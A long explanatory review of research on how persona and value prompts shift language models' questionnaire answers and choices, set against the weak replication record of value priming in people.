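# How durable and how deep are value shifts induced by prompts in language models?

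## What does it mean for a prompt to shift a model's values?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text. In research on these models, a value shift is a measurable change in the priorities a model states or acts on when a particular piece of text is added to its prompt. A single sentence telling a model that it is a person who loves power can change its answers to a psychological questionnaire, and sometimes also whether it chooses a gain for itself or for someone else. Companies write such sentences to give their assistants a character, and social scientists write them to simulate people who disagree with one another. Both need to know how long the change lasts and how much of the model's behaviour it affects.

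### How a prompt reaches the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words coded as numbers. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that govern this computation, and nothing the user types during a chat changes them.

Even models tuned for conversation process a chat as a single sequence of tokens and have no built-in mechanism for handling speakers, according to *Templates for Chat Models*, a guide from Hugging Face, which distributes open models and the software to run them. Each message has a role, usually "user" or "assistant". Software joins the messages and, according to other Hugging Face documentation, often inserts special control tokens to show the model who said what.

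Some models also have a "system" role. A system prompt contains instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation, and developers intend these instructions to take priority over what users write. The architecture processes all tokens the same way, so models have to learn this priority in training, which they do with varying success.

The model also keeps no running memory of the chat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its developer interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer resends the whole conversation with every request. To write its tenth reply, a model therefore processes the system prompt, ten user messages and the nine earlier replies as input. Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that those earlier replies need not have come from Claude, because a developer can make them up. So a model's "memory" of having cared about power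 five minutes ago is text in its input, and that text would have much the same effect if somebody else had written it.

A persona prompt tells a model to be a particular character or kind of person. A value prompt is a persona prompt that tells the model to hold or prioritise a named value. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) used both. One persona was Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who likes a challenge and spends time with her family. A reader can guess at Emily's values, but the prompt does not list them. The value prompts told the model to answer as a person who was, for example, "obeying all rules and laws". Both kinds can appear in the system prompt or in a user's message.

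### Ten values in a circle

Measuring a shift in a model's values requires a definition of a value. Much of the work on language models uses one from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that vary in importance, guide people's lives and hold across situations. Holding across situations distinguishes values from attitudes, which can be about a single tax or politician. Someone who values honesty, for example, values it at work, in sport and among friends. A value's importance is relative to that of other values, because nearly every act serves some values at the expense of others, and the trade-off between them guides behaviour.

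The theory has ten basic values. The table gives paraphrased definitions from *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021).

| Value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
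| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Control or dominance over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness |
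| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so self-direction at the bottom is next to universalism at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible because one act can often serve both, as seeking a promotion serves achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict, and Schwartz (2022) gives power and universalism as an example of a near-universal conflict. People still pursue both, but through different acts at different times. Researchers divide the circle into ten values for convenience, but it is a continuum that can be divided more finely, and a later version of the theory has nineteen.

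The circle is useful for studying prompts because researchers can use it to predict which other values should change when a prompt targets one. If a prompt that mentions only power has given a model something like a human set of priorities, achievement should rise along with power, and universalism and benevolence should fall.

### The questionnaire

The standard survey for these values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The version relevant here has 40 short descriptions of people, each suggesting one value that the person holds. One of the portraits for power begins "It is important to him to be rich" and then mentions money and expensive things. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A higher score means that the value matters more to the respondent.

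Schwartz deliberately asks respondents to compare the portrait to themselves. If they were asked to compare themselves to the portrait instead, he reasons, they might think of everything they know about themselves, fail to find it in two sentences, and overlook the likeness in values. This reasoning assumes that the respondent has a self to consult.

For scale, the average answer for the same portrait in the 2012 European Social Survey, which covered 54,673 people in 29 countries, was 3.10, or about "a little like me", according to the social science institute GESIS. A portrait of someone who wants everybody treated equally averaged 4.97.

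Raw ratings mislead, however, because some respondents say "like me" to nearly everything. GESIS recommends centring the scores when comparing priorities: take the respondent's average for one value and subtract their average over all items. For a prompted model the shift in power is then

shift = (power − overall average, with the prompt) − (power − overall average, without it).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model averages 2.0 on the power items and 4.0 overall without the prompt, and 5.5 and 3.8 with it. Its centred power score rises from −2.0 to +1.7, a shift of 3.7 points. If the prompt had only made the model more agreeable, raising its averages to 3.0 on power and 5.0 overall, the raw power score would have risen by one point but the centred score would not have changed.

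### One prompt, one portrait, one choice

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) provide a running example in *Teaching Values to Machines*. Their value prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", and a second sentence defines power as social status, prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources. They placed the prompt directly before each task and ran every prompt 100 times because a model's answers vary.

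On the portrait of the man who wants to be rich, a shift would be a change in rating from, say, 2 to 5. This would be weak evidence of a deep change, because the second sentence of the prompt is nearly Schwartz's own definition of power, and Schwartz wrote some of the PVQ's portraits directly from such definitions. A model that has just been told it values control over resources, and then rates a man who wants a lot of money as "like me", may only be showing that it understood the prompt. Even in people, the portrait doesn't measure power alone. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013) note in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that wealth is a possible source of power rather than power itself, and that the answer might reflect achievement. The other two power portraits, about giving orders and making the decisions, measure power more directly.

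The prompt also changes who "you" refers to. Without it, "you" is the model's default persona, the assistant character it shows after training, which has no use for expensive things; the prompt replaces that persona with an imagined person who might. Part of any jump in the rating comes from this change. The default persona is also an unreliable baseline. When Rozen and colleagues gave models the questionnaire with no persona, the answers either barely varied between runs or contradicted one another on items about the same value.

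Yehudai and colleagues used the Paired Charity Game to test a behavioural choice. The player receives 15 Israeli shekels and can keep or contribute them. If the player contributes, an anonymous partner gets 15 shekels and a social cause of the player's choosing gets another 15. The player first marks a leaning on a seven-point scale and then decides. If the prompt shifted the model towards power, the model would keep the money more often, perhaps in 70 runs out of 100 with the prompt against 20 without it (these numbers are again invented). The prompt mentions neither charity nor partners, so the game is a harder test than the portrait. But the model neither gains nor loses money and only states what it would do, so the game is somewhere between a questionnaire and real conduct, such as sending an email or moving funds on a user's behalf.

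### Three senses of "value shift"

A prompt could shift a model's values in three senses, and the example involves the first two. The model's self-description changes if it rates the portraits differently, and its conduct changes if it chooses differently in tasks other than describing itself. In the third sense, the model's internal state changes, so that something in its computation represents power as worth pursuing and helps produce its choices.

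Researchers on human values long ago faced the gap between what people say they value and how they act. Schwartz concedes that self-reports might be largely lip service, but he lists behaviours that the ratings do track, including voting, choice of occupation and consumer purchases. That evidence lets a psychologist treat a person's ratings as a rough guide to their conduct. It does not carry over to language models, which could have learned how power-loving people fill in questionnaires without acting like them anywhere else. Yehudai and colleagues find that prompted models' ratings and choices go together roughly as people's do, but they expressly make no claim about the models' internal psychological states.

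### What "lasting" means when the prompt never leaves

Durability is an odd concept to apply to a prompted model, because the model normally doesn't need to retain the prompt's effect between replies. The prompt stays at the top of the conversation, and the model processes it again before every reply. By contrast, if a person reads a sentence about power and still acts differently an hour later, something in the person has retained the effect.

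While a prompt remains in the context, its effect can fade because the prompt stays the same length as the text around it grows, and other material can outweigh it. If a developer deletes the prompt but keeps the conversation, the effect can persist only through text written under the prompt's influence, above all the model's own replies. If the developer deletes the conversation too, no effect can remain, since the weights never changed. A prompt's effect could therefore last as long as the prompt is present and disappear once it is removed. That would matter a good deal to anyone who says that the prompt gave the model new values, though hardly at all to an operator who never removes the system prompt.

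### Four tests of depth

**Persistence over turns.** A researcher gives the prompted model the portrait and the charity game, holds a long conversation with it about something else, and then repeats both measurements. An unprompted copy must go through the same steps, because conversation alone can change a model's answers. The shift passes if the gap between the two copies stays about as wide, and fails if the prompted copy's answers drift back to those of the unprompted copy. The test is harder if the researcher deletes the prompt before the second measurement.

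**Transfer to unrelated tasks.** The task must be one that the prompt neither names nor describes, such as advising a chess club on how to pick its treasurer. Values hold across situations by definition, so a "value" that shows up only on questions about power hardly counts as one. To pass, the advice must move in the direction the circle predicts, towards rank and control and away from equal say. The test fails if the advice is no different from the unprompted model's. It also fails if the power prompt disrupts the model generally, for example by making it worse at arithmetic, because that is damage rather than transfer.

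To test **resistance to pressure**, a user objects that keeping the money is selfish, or repeatedly asks for a different answer. The shift passes if the model keeps its choice unless someone entitled to withdraw the prompt does so. It fails if an objection alone brings back the unprompted answer. Whether passing is desirable depends on the values the prompt induces. An operator who has told a sales assistant to put honesty first wants the instruction to hold, while most people would want a power-hungry persona to give way.

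**Presence in internal representations.** As a model runs, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations, which researchers can record. Changing the prompt changes the activations, so a difference alone is not enough to pass this test. The test needs a value vector, which is a direction in the activations that separates responses expressing power from responses that don't. Researchers should find this vector using material other than the prompt under study. The shift passes if the prompt moves the activations along that direction even on tasks that have little to do with its wording, and if moving the activations back undoes the change in the model's choices. It fails if the activations don't move along that direction, or if they move only because the word "power" appeared earlier in the text.

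## How well has value priming held up in people?

Value priming produced striking early results in people but has held up poorly since. Priming means exposing a person to a cue in order to influence their later thought or behaviour without instructing them. Psychologists were using it to try to shift people's priorities long before anyone tried to shift a language model's with a few words. The claim that a few words about success or honesty can activate a value, and so change what people do, looks like a close human precedent for the value prompt.

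### How a priming experiment works

Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, describe the experiment that later priming studies followed. In 1996 the psychologist John Bargh and two colleagues asked 34 students at New York University to make sentences from jumbled lists of words, such as "they her respect see usually". Depending on the group, the lists contained polite words, rude words or neither. Each student then had to fetch the experimenter, who was chatting with a friend. Students who had unscrambled rude sentences were more likely to interrupt.

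In most later experiments, a cover task exposes people to the cue, a control group does the same task with neutral words (such as names of furniture), and an apparently unrelated task then measures behaviour. Many researchers finish with a "funnel debriefing", in which they ask participants what they thought was going on, starting with vague questions and becoming more specific. They may drop the data of anyone who guessed, because participants may notice the words but aren't supposed to connect them with what they do next. *Smelly primes*, an article on priming with odours, includes this lack of awareness in its definition of priming.

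People recognise "nurse" as a word more quickly if they have just read "doctor", and this kind of priming is not disputed. Hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated such effects, according to *Priming of Social Distance*. The disputed kind, social priming, adds the claim that an activated idea also affects judgement and behaviour.

### The original value-priming experiments

Value priming is social priming in which the cue names or suggests a value. Since values are goals, activating one should make people more likely to see a situation as a chance to act on it. For example, someone thinking about achievement would see a word puzzle as a chance to succeed, while someone else may see it as a boring task.

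*Motivated decision-making* (Verplanken and Holland, 2002) reported six studies of the link between values and behaviour. Priming environmental values led participants to pay more attention to environmental information, give it more weight and choose greener products, but only if they already regarded those values as central to who they were. Drawing people's attention to themselves also increased donations among those with central altruistic values. On this account, a prime activates a value the person already has rather than creating a new one.

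Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, used Schwartz's circle to predict the side effects of priming. If values on opposite sides of the circle conflict, priming one should increase behaviour that serves it and reduce behaviour that serves its opposite. The team tested this in four priming experiments on students at Cardiff University, using scrambled sentences in the first two and a memory task in the other two.

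| Students | Values primed | Behaviour measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | Tradition or stimulation | Rating oneself as better than the average student | On negative traits, less self-flattery after tradition and more after stimulation; no difference on positive traits |
| 58 | Security or self-direction | How soon students replaced a leaky pen or wiped off sticky crayon | Security group cleaned up sooner than self-direction group; neither differed significantly from the control group |
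| 60 | Security or self-direction | Requests for more information per unknown quiz answer | 0.46 after self-direction, 0.24 after security, 0.36 in the control group; neither differed significantly from the control group |
| 112 | Achievement or benevolence | Words found in a puzzle; unpaid time volunteered for research | Each prime raised the matching behaviour; achievement lowered volunteering, and benevolence lowered puzzle scores marginally |

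The main strength of these experiments is that the pattern follows the circle every time. The middle two are weaker than they sound in the paper's abstract. According to the abstract, priming security increased cleanliness, but the difference from the control group could easily be due to chance. With around 20 students per group, only a very large effect would have shown up reliably.

The last experiment found very large effects from a list of words that students had memorised a few minutes earlier. Psychologists usually express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The achievement prime raised puzzle scores by about 0.9 standard deviations over the control group, and the benevolence prime raised volunteering by about 1.0.

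Other teams got positive results too. Guath and Juslin, at Uppsala University, primed participants with either the pro-social or the superficial, self-enhancing side of the "American stereotype". Those primed with the self-enhancing side recommended higher electricity consumption for the average American.

### What the averages show

In a meta-analysis, Weingarten and colleagues averaged 352 effects from 133 studies that exposed people to words linked to an action or goal and then measured their behaviour. They excluded measures of attitudes and intentions. The average effect was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model. An effect of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen person from a primed group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from a control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if priming had no effect.

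Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, later assembled a larger set of 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37. They included a wider range of cues, some that suggest an action, such as "go", and some that suggest no particular action, such as "church" or a picture of banknotes. Both kinds worked about equally well.

In two large meta-analyses, priming changed behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation, but both depend on what researchers chose to report.

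Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. Suppose that priming has no effect, and that 200 teams each test it on 63 people in two roughly equal groups. By the usual statistical threshold, about five teams will find a significant effect in the predicted direction by chance. With so few people, the difference between groups must be at least half a standard deviation to pass that threshold. If only those five teams publish, every published paper will report a sizeable effect, and so will a meta-analysis that averages them.

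The same filter also inflates real effects. A study of 63 people would detect a true effect of 0.35 only about a quarter of the time, when chance had exaggerated it. *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, a replication study, concludes from the Weingarten average that if the effect is real, earlier studies probably overestimated it and only studies with large samples will find it again.

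Weingarten and colleagues tested for this problem. In a shorter companion paper, *On priming action* (2016), they report that trim-and-fill, a method that adds imaginary missing studies until the spread of results looks symmetrical, lowered the average effect only to about 0.31. They also found no signs of p-hacking (trying out analyses until one passes the significance threshold) in the significant results, but the typical study was too small to detect the effect. In a 2022 manuscript, an earlier version of the larger meta-analysis, Dai and colleagues quote one complaint that these checks were not state of the art, and give the need for better ones as a reason to repeat the work. Their newer methods still left a clear positive average.

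### What happened when other laboratories tried

Researchers have also rerun the old experiments with more people. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 published findings. A close replication tries to follow the original method as exactly as possible. The original studies averaged 63 participants and the replications 434. The average effect fell from 0.72 in the originals to 0.14 in the replications, and only 12 of the 70 replications found a significant effect in the original direction.

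All 12 successful replications came from teams that included an author of the original study. Such teams made 18 attempts, with an average effect of 0.40. Independent teams made the other 52 attempts, and none succeeded. Their average effect was 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way, which rules out an average even a tenth as large as the one in the meta-analyses.

Mac Giolla and colleagues argue that the two methods disagree so badly because a meta-analysis of biased studies is itself biased. They say the available corrections can't be trusted to fix this, because how well they work depends on how common questionable research practices are in the field, which nobody knows. Replications are more likely to avoid this bias, especially if the researchers preregister them by publicly committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. They then can't switch to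 whichever outcome worked without anyone noticing. In the review, preregistered replications had an average effect size of 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the rest.

Replications also have a selection problem, since researchers may prefer to retest famous findings that already look suspicious. The review covers social priming in general rather than value priming specifically. The most direct evidence on values comes from *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations*, which used several established priming methods on a large online sample and a sample of the general population. It found no strong and consistent effects on people's values, behaviour or intentions. This is compatible with small or patchy effects, but not with anything like the results at Cardiff.

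Values correlated with choices in both samples, as in earlier research, so the questionnaires did measure something related to behaviour, and the failure was in the priming. As the researchers note, the correlation can't show whether values cause the choices, and an effective prime would have been a good way to test that.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of priming predict that a prime's effect will fade quickly if the prime only makes an idea easier to think of. If it activates a goal, they expect the effect to last or even grow until the person gets a chance to satisfy the goal. They also expect this effect to be stronger when the goal matters to the person.

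The meta-analyses give some support to the idea that priming works better when people value the primed behaviour. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects when the behaviour was valuable to participants, for example because a reward came with it. The effect decayed over time when the behaviour mattered little, but it held up when the behaviour mattered and the study gave people no chance to satisfy the goal in the meantime. Dai and colleagues found that lowering the value of a behaviour weakened the effect of primes that named a behaviour, but not of other primes. Verplanken and Holland's finding that only people who already cared responded is also consistent with this idea.

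The idea that a prime nudges people who already hold the value also suggests an excuse for failed replications. If the prime moves a third of participants by 0.6 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest, the average effect will be 0.2, which a modest study will usually miss but a large one should detect. The idea is reasonable and deserves a large preregistered test by someone with no stake in the answer.

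A broader defence is that priming depends on context. A cue that worked on New York students in the 1990s may do nothing elsewhere, so a replication can copy the procedure exactly and still fail to recreate the psychological conditions. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept that this could explain any single failure, but it would have to explain 52 failures out of 52, by more than 160 researchers. Others have suggested that the replicators lacked the original researchers' flair, but that flair would then have to be very rare. If an effect appears only under conditions that nobody can specify in advance, no experiment can show that it doesn't exist.

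Dai and colleagues concluded that their results should reassure the field, which could move on from whether priming exists to how it works. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack attacked that conclusion in August 2026 in *Priming*, a post on the blog Replication Index. His strongest objection is that only three of the 224 reports in the meta-analysis were preregistered, and by his account their average effect was about 0.02, against 0.37 for the rest. Three reports are too few to prove much, as Dai and colleagues had pointed out. But Schimmack complains that Dai and colleagues treat positive results without preregistration as evidence and preregistered failures as inconclusive. The near-zero figure also matches what the independent replications found.

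Schimmack also objects to the word "robust". The studies in the meta-analysis vary so much that their average is a poor guide to any one of them. A prediction interval, the range in which the effect of the next study should fall, is more useful, and a reanalysis he cites puts its lower end below zero. Someone planning a new priming experiment based on the meta-analysis therefore can't be confident of even the direction of the effect. Schimmack's verdict is milder than his post's subtitle, *A Pathological Paradigm*. He accepts that some incidental cues may affect behaviour, but denies that anyone has identified a procedure that reliably produces the effect.

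The goal theory also has little data behind it. Schimmack points out that 89% of the studies didn't manipulate how valuable the goal was, and 82% put no filler task between the prime and the behaviour. Claims about what strengthens or prolongs priming therefore come from a small part of an already doubtful literature.

On balance, the evidence is against value priming in people. The positive studies are small, and the preregistered attempts found no reliable effect. The average effect of a third of a standard deviation could reflect a modest real effect, but it could also reflect no effect and many unpublished null results. The independent replications favour the second explanation.

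### How long do shifts in people's values last?

When priming researchers have studied duration at all, they have mostly tested delays of minutes. The delays that Weingarten and colleagues list between prime and behaviour are three, five and eight minutes. One set of consumer experiments primed people with either thrift or prestige and found a stronger effect on their choices after eight minutes than after three, as the goal theory predicts. Across the literature, the meta-analysis found "some evidence" that goal effects persist. This is weak support for lasting effects, given the problems with the immediate ones.

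People's value priorities normally change slowly, over years, but more forceful methods than priming can speed this up. Maio and colleagues used one of these methods, value self-confrontation, in a fifth experiment with 175 students. Each student ranked 16 values and then saw a made-up ranking that put one group of values on top and was presented as the average for students at the university. The students compared it with their own ranking, read a flattering explanation of what it showed about their peers, and wrote an explanation themselves. They then ranked 16 other values.

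Students who had seen helpfulness and equality at the top of the list moved related values, such as honesty and social justice, up by an average of 2.3 places and moved wealth, authority and similar values down by 2.6. Values at right angles on the circle stayed about where they were. A ranking forces some values down whenever others go up, but it doesn't determine which ones, so the pattern is good evidence that people's values are connected as Schwartz describes.

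The experiment measured the change straight away, but Maio and colleagues report that earlier uses of self-confrontation had produced changes that lasted more than six months. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites a 30-minute intervention whose effects were still detectable four weeks later, and a review of 25 experiments in which attempts to manipulate values had small to medium effects. Some of those experiments used primes, but others asked people to analyse their reasons for holding a value or made them dissatisfied with their priorities. The long-lasting changes seem to come from procedures in which people know which value is at issue and do some work on it.

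In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported a shift in people's values that appeared and faded within half an hour. They tested whether talking to a language model changes the user's values even when the conversation isn't meant to change them. They recruited 200 American adults and told them that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI. In each of three rounds, participants read a real person's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in 19 items from a newer version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The dilemmas set personal interests against social ones. In one, someone had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

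Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had instructed the models to help participants think, without recommending anything or arguing for any value. A control group of 50 read a fixed text the researchers had compiled from the three models' output.

Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a model shifted towards personal over social values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift was in self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power and achievement. Concern for others hardly fell in the raw ratings, but it fell in the centred scores, mainly because participants' average rating across all values had gone up.

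The third round took about six minutes and involved a new dilemma and no AI. By the end of it, the differences from the control group had almost disappeared. About a third of this narrowing came from the control group's scores, which kept drifting in the direction the other groups had moved, and the rest came from the other groups falling back towards where they had started.

The result is more credible because the experiment was preregistered and three different models produced nearly the same shift. But it is a single experiment, and the conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so the extra time spent on the dilemma could explain part of the difference. We also don't know whether the shift faded because time had passed or because participants were now thinking about a new dilemma. Rahman and colleagues interpret the shift as a temporary change in the values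 that are active during a judgement, not in the person's underlying priorities.

Models that do try to persuade can have longer-lasting effects. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues that the same paper cites, five-minute chats with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

### Why a prompt is not a prime

A value prompt does something quite different from a prime, so the fact that priming mostly fails in people doesn't imply that value prompts will fail in models. Nor would a large effect of prompts on models show that priming works in people.

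A prime is supposed to work without the participant recognising it as an influence. Priming researchers therefore worry about demand characteristics, the cues in a study that let participants work out what the researcher expects and act on it. For example, an experimenter might have a student memorise the words "helpful", "honest" and "forgiving", then ask her for unpaid help. If she notices the connection, she may volunteer because she thinks the researcher expects it. Her helpfulness would then be no evidence that the words had activated her values.

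Debriefing identifies some of these participants. Maio and colleagues dropped five of the 112 students in that experiment for being suspicious. But debriefing can't identify people who guessed the study's purpose and don't admit it, and many researchers don't check for suspicion this way. Schimmack notes that 84% of the effects in the Dai meta-analysis came from primes that people could consciously see, and that only 38% came from studies with a funnel debriefing. Some apparent priming effects may therefore come from people doing what they thought the experimenter wanted.

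A value prompt consists entirely of a demand, meaning a cue about which answers are expected. If a psychologist read the power prompt from Yehudai and colleagues to a student and then handed over a values questionnaire, the student would presumably give high ratings to the portraits about money and giving orders. Nobody would call this priming, because the student would be following an instruction and could do the same for benevolence a minute later without caring about either value.

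Following an instruction takes only understanding and willingness, and developers train chat models for both. We should therefore expect value prompts to have a large immediate effect on a model's answers. Verplanken and Holland's primes worked only on people who already held the primed value, whereas people and models can follow a role-play instruction whether or not they hold the value it describes.

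Primes and prompts also differ in whether they are still present when the behavior is measured. The sentences about rudeness were gone by the time the students in New York went looking for the experimenter, whereas a system prompt stays in the model's input. Copying the priming procedure faithfully would not remove this difference. If a researcher gave a model a scrambled-sentence exercise full of words about power, with no instruction to value power, and then presented the charity game, the exercise would still be in the context while the model made its choice. Deleting the exercise and the model's answers would match the human experiment more closely, but would leave nothing to produce an effect.

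Researchers can test prompts with the same methods that exposed the weakness of priming. P-hacking is faster with prompts, because a researcher can try dozens of wordings of a value prompt on several models in an afternoon and report the combination that worked best. But replication is also far easier. An independent team can run the same prompt on the same version of an open model, and if the effect doesn't appear, it will be hard to blame the failure on the participants' mood or the experimenter's flair.

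## How large and how orderly is the shift right after the prompt?

A value prompt changes a model's questionnaire answers immediately and by a large amount. Ratings of values the prompt doesn't mention change too, mostly in the directions Schwartz's circle predicts.

Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They wrote one persona for and one against each of the ten values, plus a neutral one for comparison. Under each persona, the model answered a revised PVQ 300 times. This version has 57 items and splits the ten values into 19 narrower ones. For every value, the model scored higher under the persona for it than under the neutral persona, and lower under the persona against it. Under the personas against stimulation and self-direction, the model answered much as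 it did under those for conformity, tradition and security, which are on the other side of the circle.

On the items about dominating others, the gap between the power persona and the neutral one is about nine standard deviations, while priming effects in people averaged about a third of one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the human standard deviation reflects differences between people, while the one here reflects only how much one model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt again, which is very little.

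The personas were also mostly more extreme than the median person in a reference sample from 49 cultural groups. Security was the exception. The persona for security scored below the median person on the safety of society, and the persona against it scored above the median on personal safety.

### Do the other values move as they do in people?

Rozen and colleagues tested whether models' ratings of different values rise and fall together as people's do. They gave the 57-item questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each session covered the whole questionnaire, and they ran 300 sessions for each of five kinds of prompt.

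The researchers first calculated the correlation between each pair of values across the 300 sessions, as a psychologist would across 300 people. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a flat map, where values that rise and fall together are close and values that move in opposite directions are far apart. In human data, the values on this map roughly form Schwartz's circle. Finally, they used Procrustes analysis to fit the model's map to the human one as closely as possible. The misfit score is the sum of the squared distances that remain between matching points, so zero is a perfect match.

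| Prompt | Misfit, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Short persona written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value prompt | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The ranges cover all the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Value prompts usually gave the best fit, though one Gemma model fit slightly better when the prompt gave it a made-up age, job and hobby.

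When models were given only the questionnaire, their answers were nearly identical, which left little variation to correlate. The answers could also differ sharply from people's. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first among the 19 values and caring for the people close to it 18th, whereas people rank obeying rules 16th and caring for those close to them first.

The value prompts did better because each one changed the whole profile. The prompted value scored highest, and the values next to it on the circle scored nearly as high. Scores then fell with distance around the circle, following a smooth wave in every model except Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt described only one value, so the rest of the pattern came from the models.

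However, the human-like map describes the whole set of sessions, not any single session. If different prompts each raise the values on one arc of the circle and lower those on the opposite arc, the pooled answers will form a circle. In people, the correlations come from existing differences between respondents, whereas here the researchers created the differences through the prompts.

### Do values predict other answers as they do in people?

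Yehudai and colleagues ran a much larger study, with ten value prompts, seven models and over five million questions. They began with yes-or-no questions about politics, religion, ethics and personality. Prompts for openness to change and for conservation produced opposing patterns of agreement, and so did prompts for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Models agreed with conservative political statements more often under the conservation and self-enhancement prompts, which matches research on people.

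They then gave the models the 40-item PVQ and compared maps in the same way as Rozen and colleagues. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

structure score = 1 − misfit.

Comparing models with a human population required deciding how many simulated people of each kind to include. About 53% of people have no single dominant value. The mix that worked best on average used the unprompted model for that group and divided the rest among the ten value prompts according to how common each dominant value is. With this mix, the seven models scored between 0.77 and 0.88. The lowest score across all five mixes was 0.71. Newer and larger models had no clear advantage. For example, Flan-T5-XXL, from 2022, scored 0.80, the same as the much newer GPT-OSS-120B.

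The second score concerns the link between values and behaviour. For each value and each behaviour, the researchers calculated a correlation across runs, for example between a model's power rating and its choice in the charity game. This gives a grid of correlations for the model, and earlier studies of people supply a matching grid. Then

behaviour score = correlation between the human grid and the model's grid.

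A score of 1 would mean that values and behaviours are linked in the same pattern in both, and a score of 0 would mean that the patterns are unrelated.

| Measure | What respondents report | Source of the human grid | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired Charity Game | Whether they would keep or contribute 15 shekels | 46 Israeli business students | 0.78 |
| Everyday Behavior Questionnaire | How often they did 85 things in the past year | About 2,000 people in four countries | 0.73 |
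| Big Five Inventory-2 | Their personality | 246 Israeli psychology students | 0.64 |
| Donation causes | How likely they are to give to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 0.45 |
| Prosocialness Scale | How often they help, share and comfort | 585 young Italian adults | 0.39 |

Most of the paper's measures of behaviour are also questionnaires. Some ask how often the model did something in the past year, but a model has no past year to report on. The charity game comes closest to a real decision, but its human comparison data come from 46 students, too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The paper marks nearly all the scores as statistically significant, but its test treats 100 resamplings of the same data as 100 independent observations, so almost any average above zero would pass.

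Still, the scores are high enough, in enough models, to show that the answers are organized in a broadly human way. They don't show whether the shifts are human in size, because this version of Procrustes analysis resizes the model's map to fit the human one, and a correlation stays the same if every number in the model's grid doubles. A model that plays a power-lover as a caricature could therefore score as well as one that resembles a real ambitious person.

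### Do prompts exaggerate?

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured the size of the shift. They gave seven open models demographic personas, such as a left-wing person or someone aged 80 or over, and compared the changes in PVQ scores with the differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey. The scores mostly moved in the right direction, but the models exaggerated the group differences more than threefold. The shifts averaged about 0.7 times the spread of the model's ordinary scores across the ten values, while the equivalent figure for people was 0.2.

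Value prompts probably exaggerate more than this, because they ask for a person with one dominant value, which many people don't have.

Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents have run into the same difficulty. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites evidence that simulated people can be caricatures of their social groups, with exaggerated stereotypical traits and too little variety within each group. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) suggests this happens because a phrase meant to produce one answer may also activate traits that usually go with that answer but don't belong to the person being simulated. The researchers therefore told the model that wrote their persona descriptions to guard against such associations.

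The orderly spread around the circle may be an example of this. In people, valuing power and valuing achievement are only loosely correlated, and many people want one without the other. A model that always raises both reproduces the direction of that correlation but makes it too strong.

### Which prompts shift values most?

Prompts that only name a value are less effective than prompts that also define it. When Yehudai and colleagues removed the definition and kept the name, the expected oppositions between values appeared less consistently.

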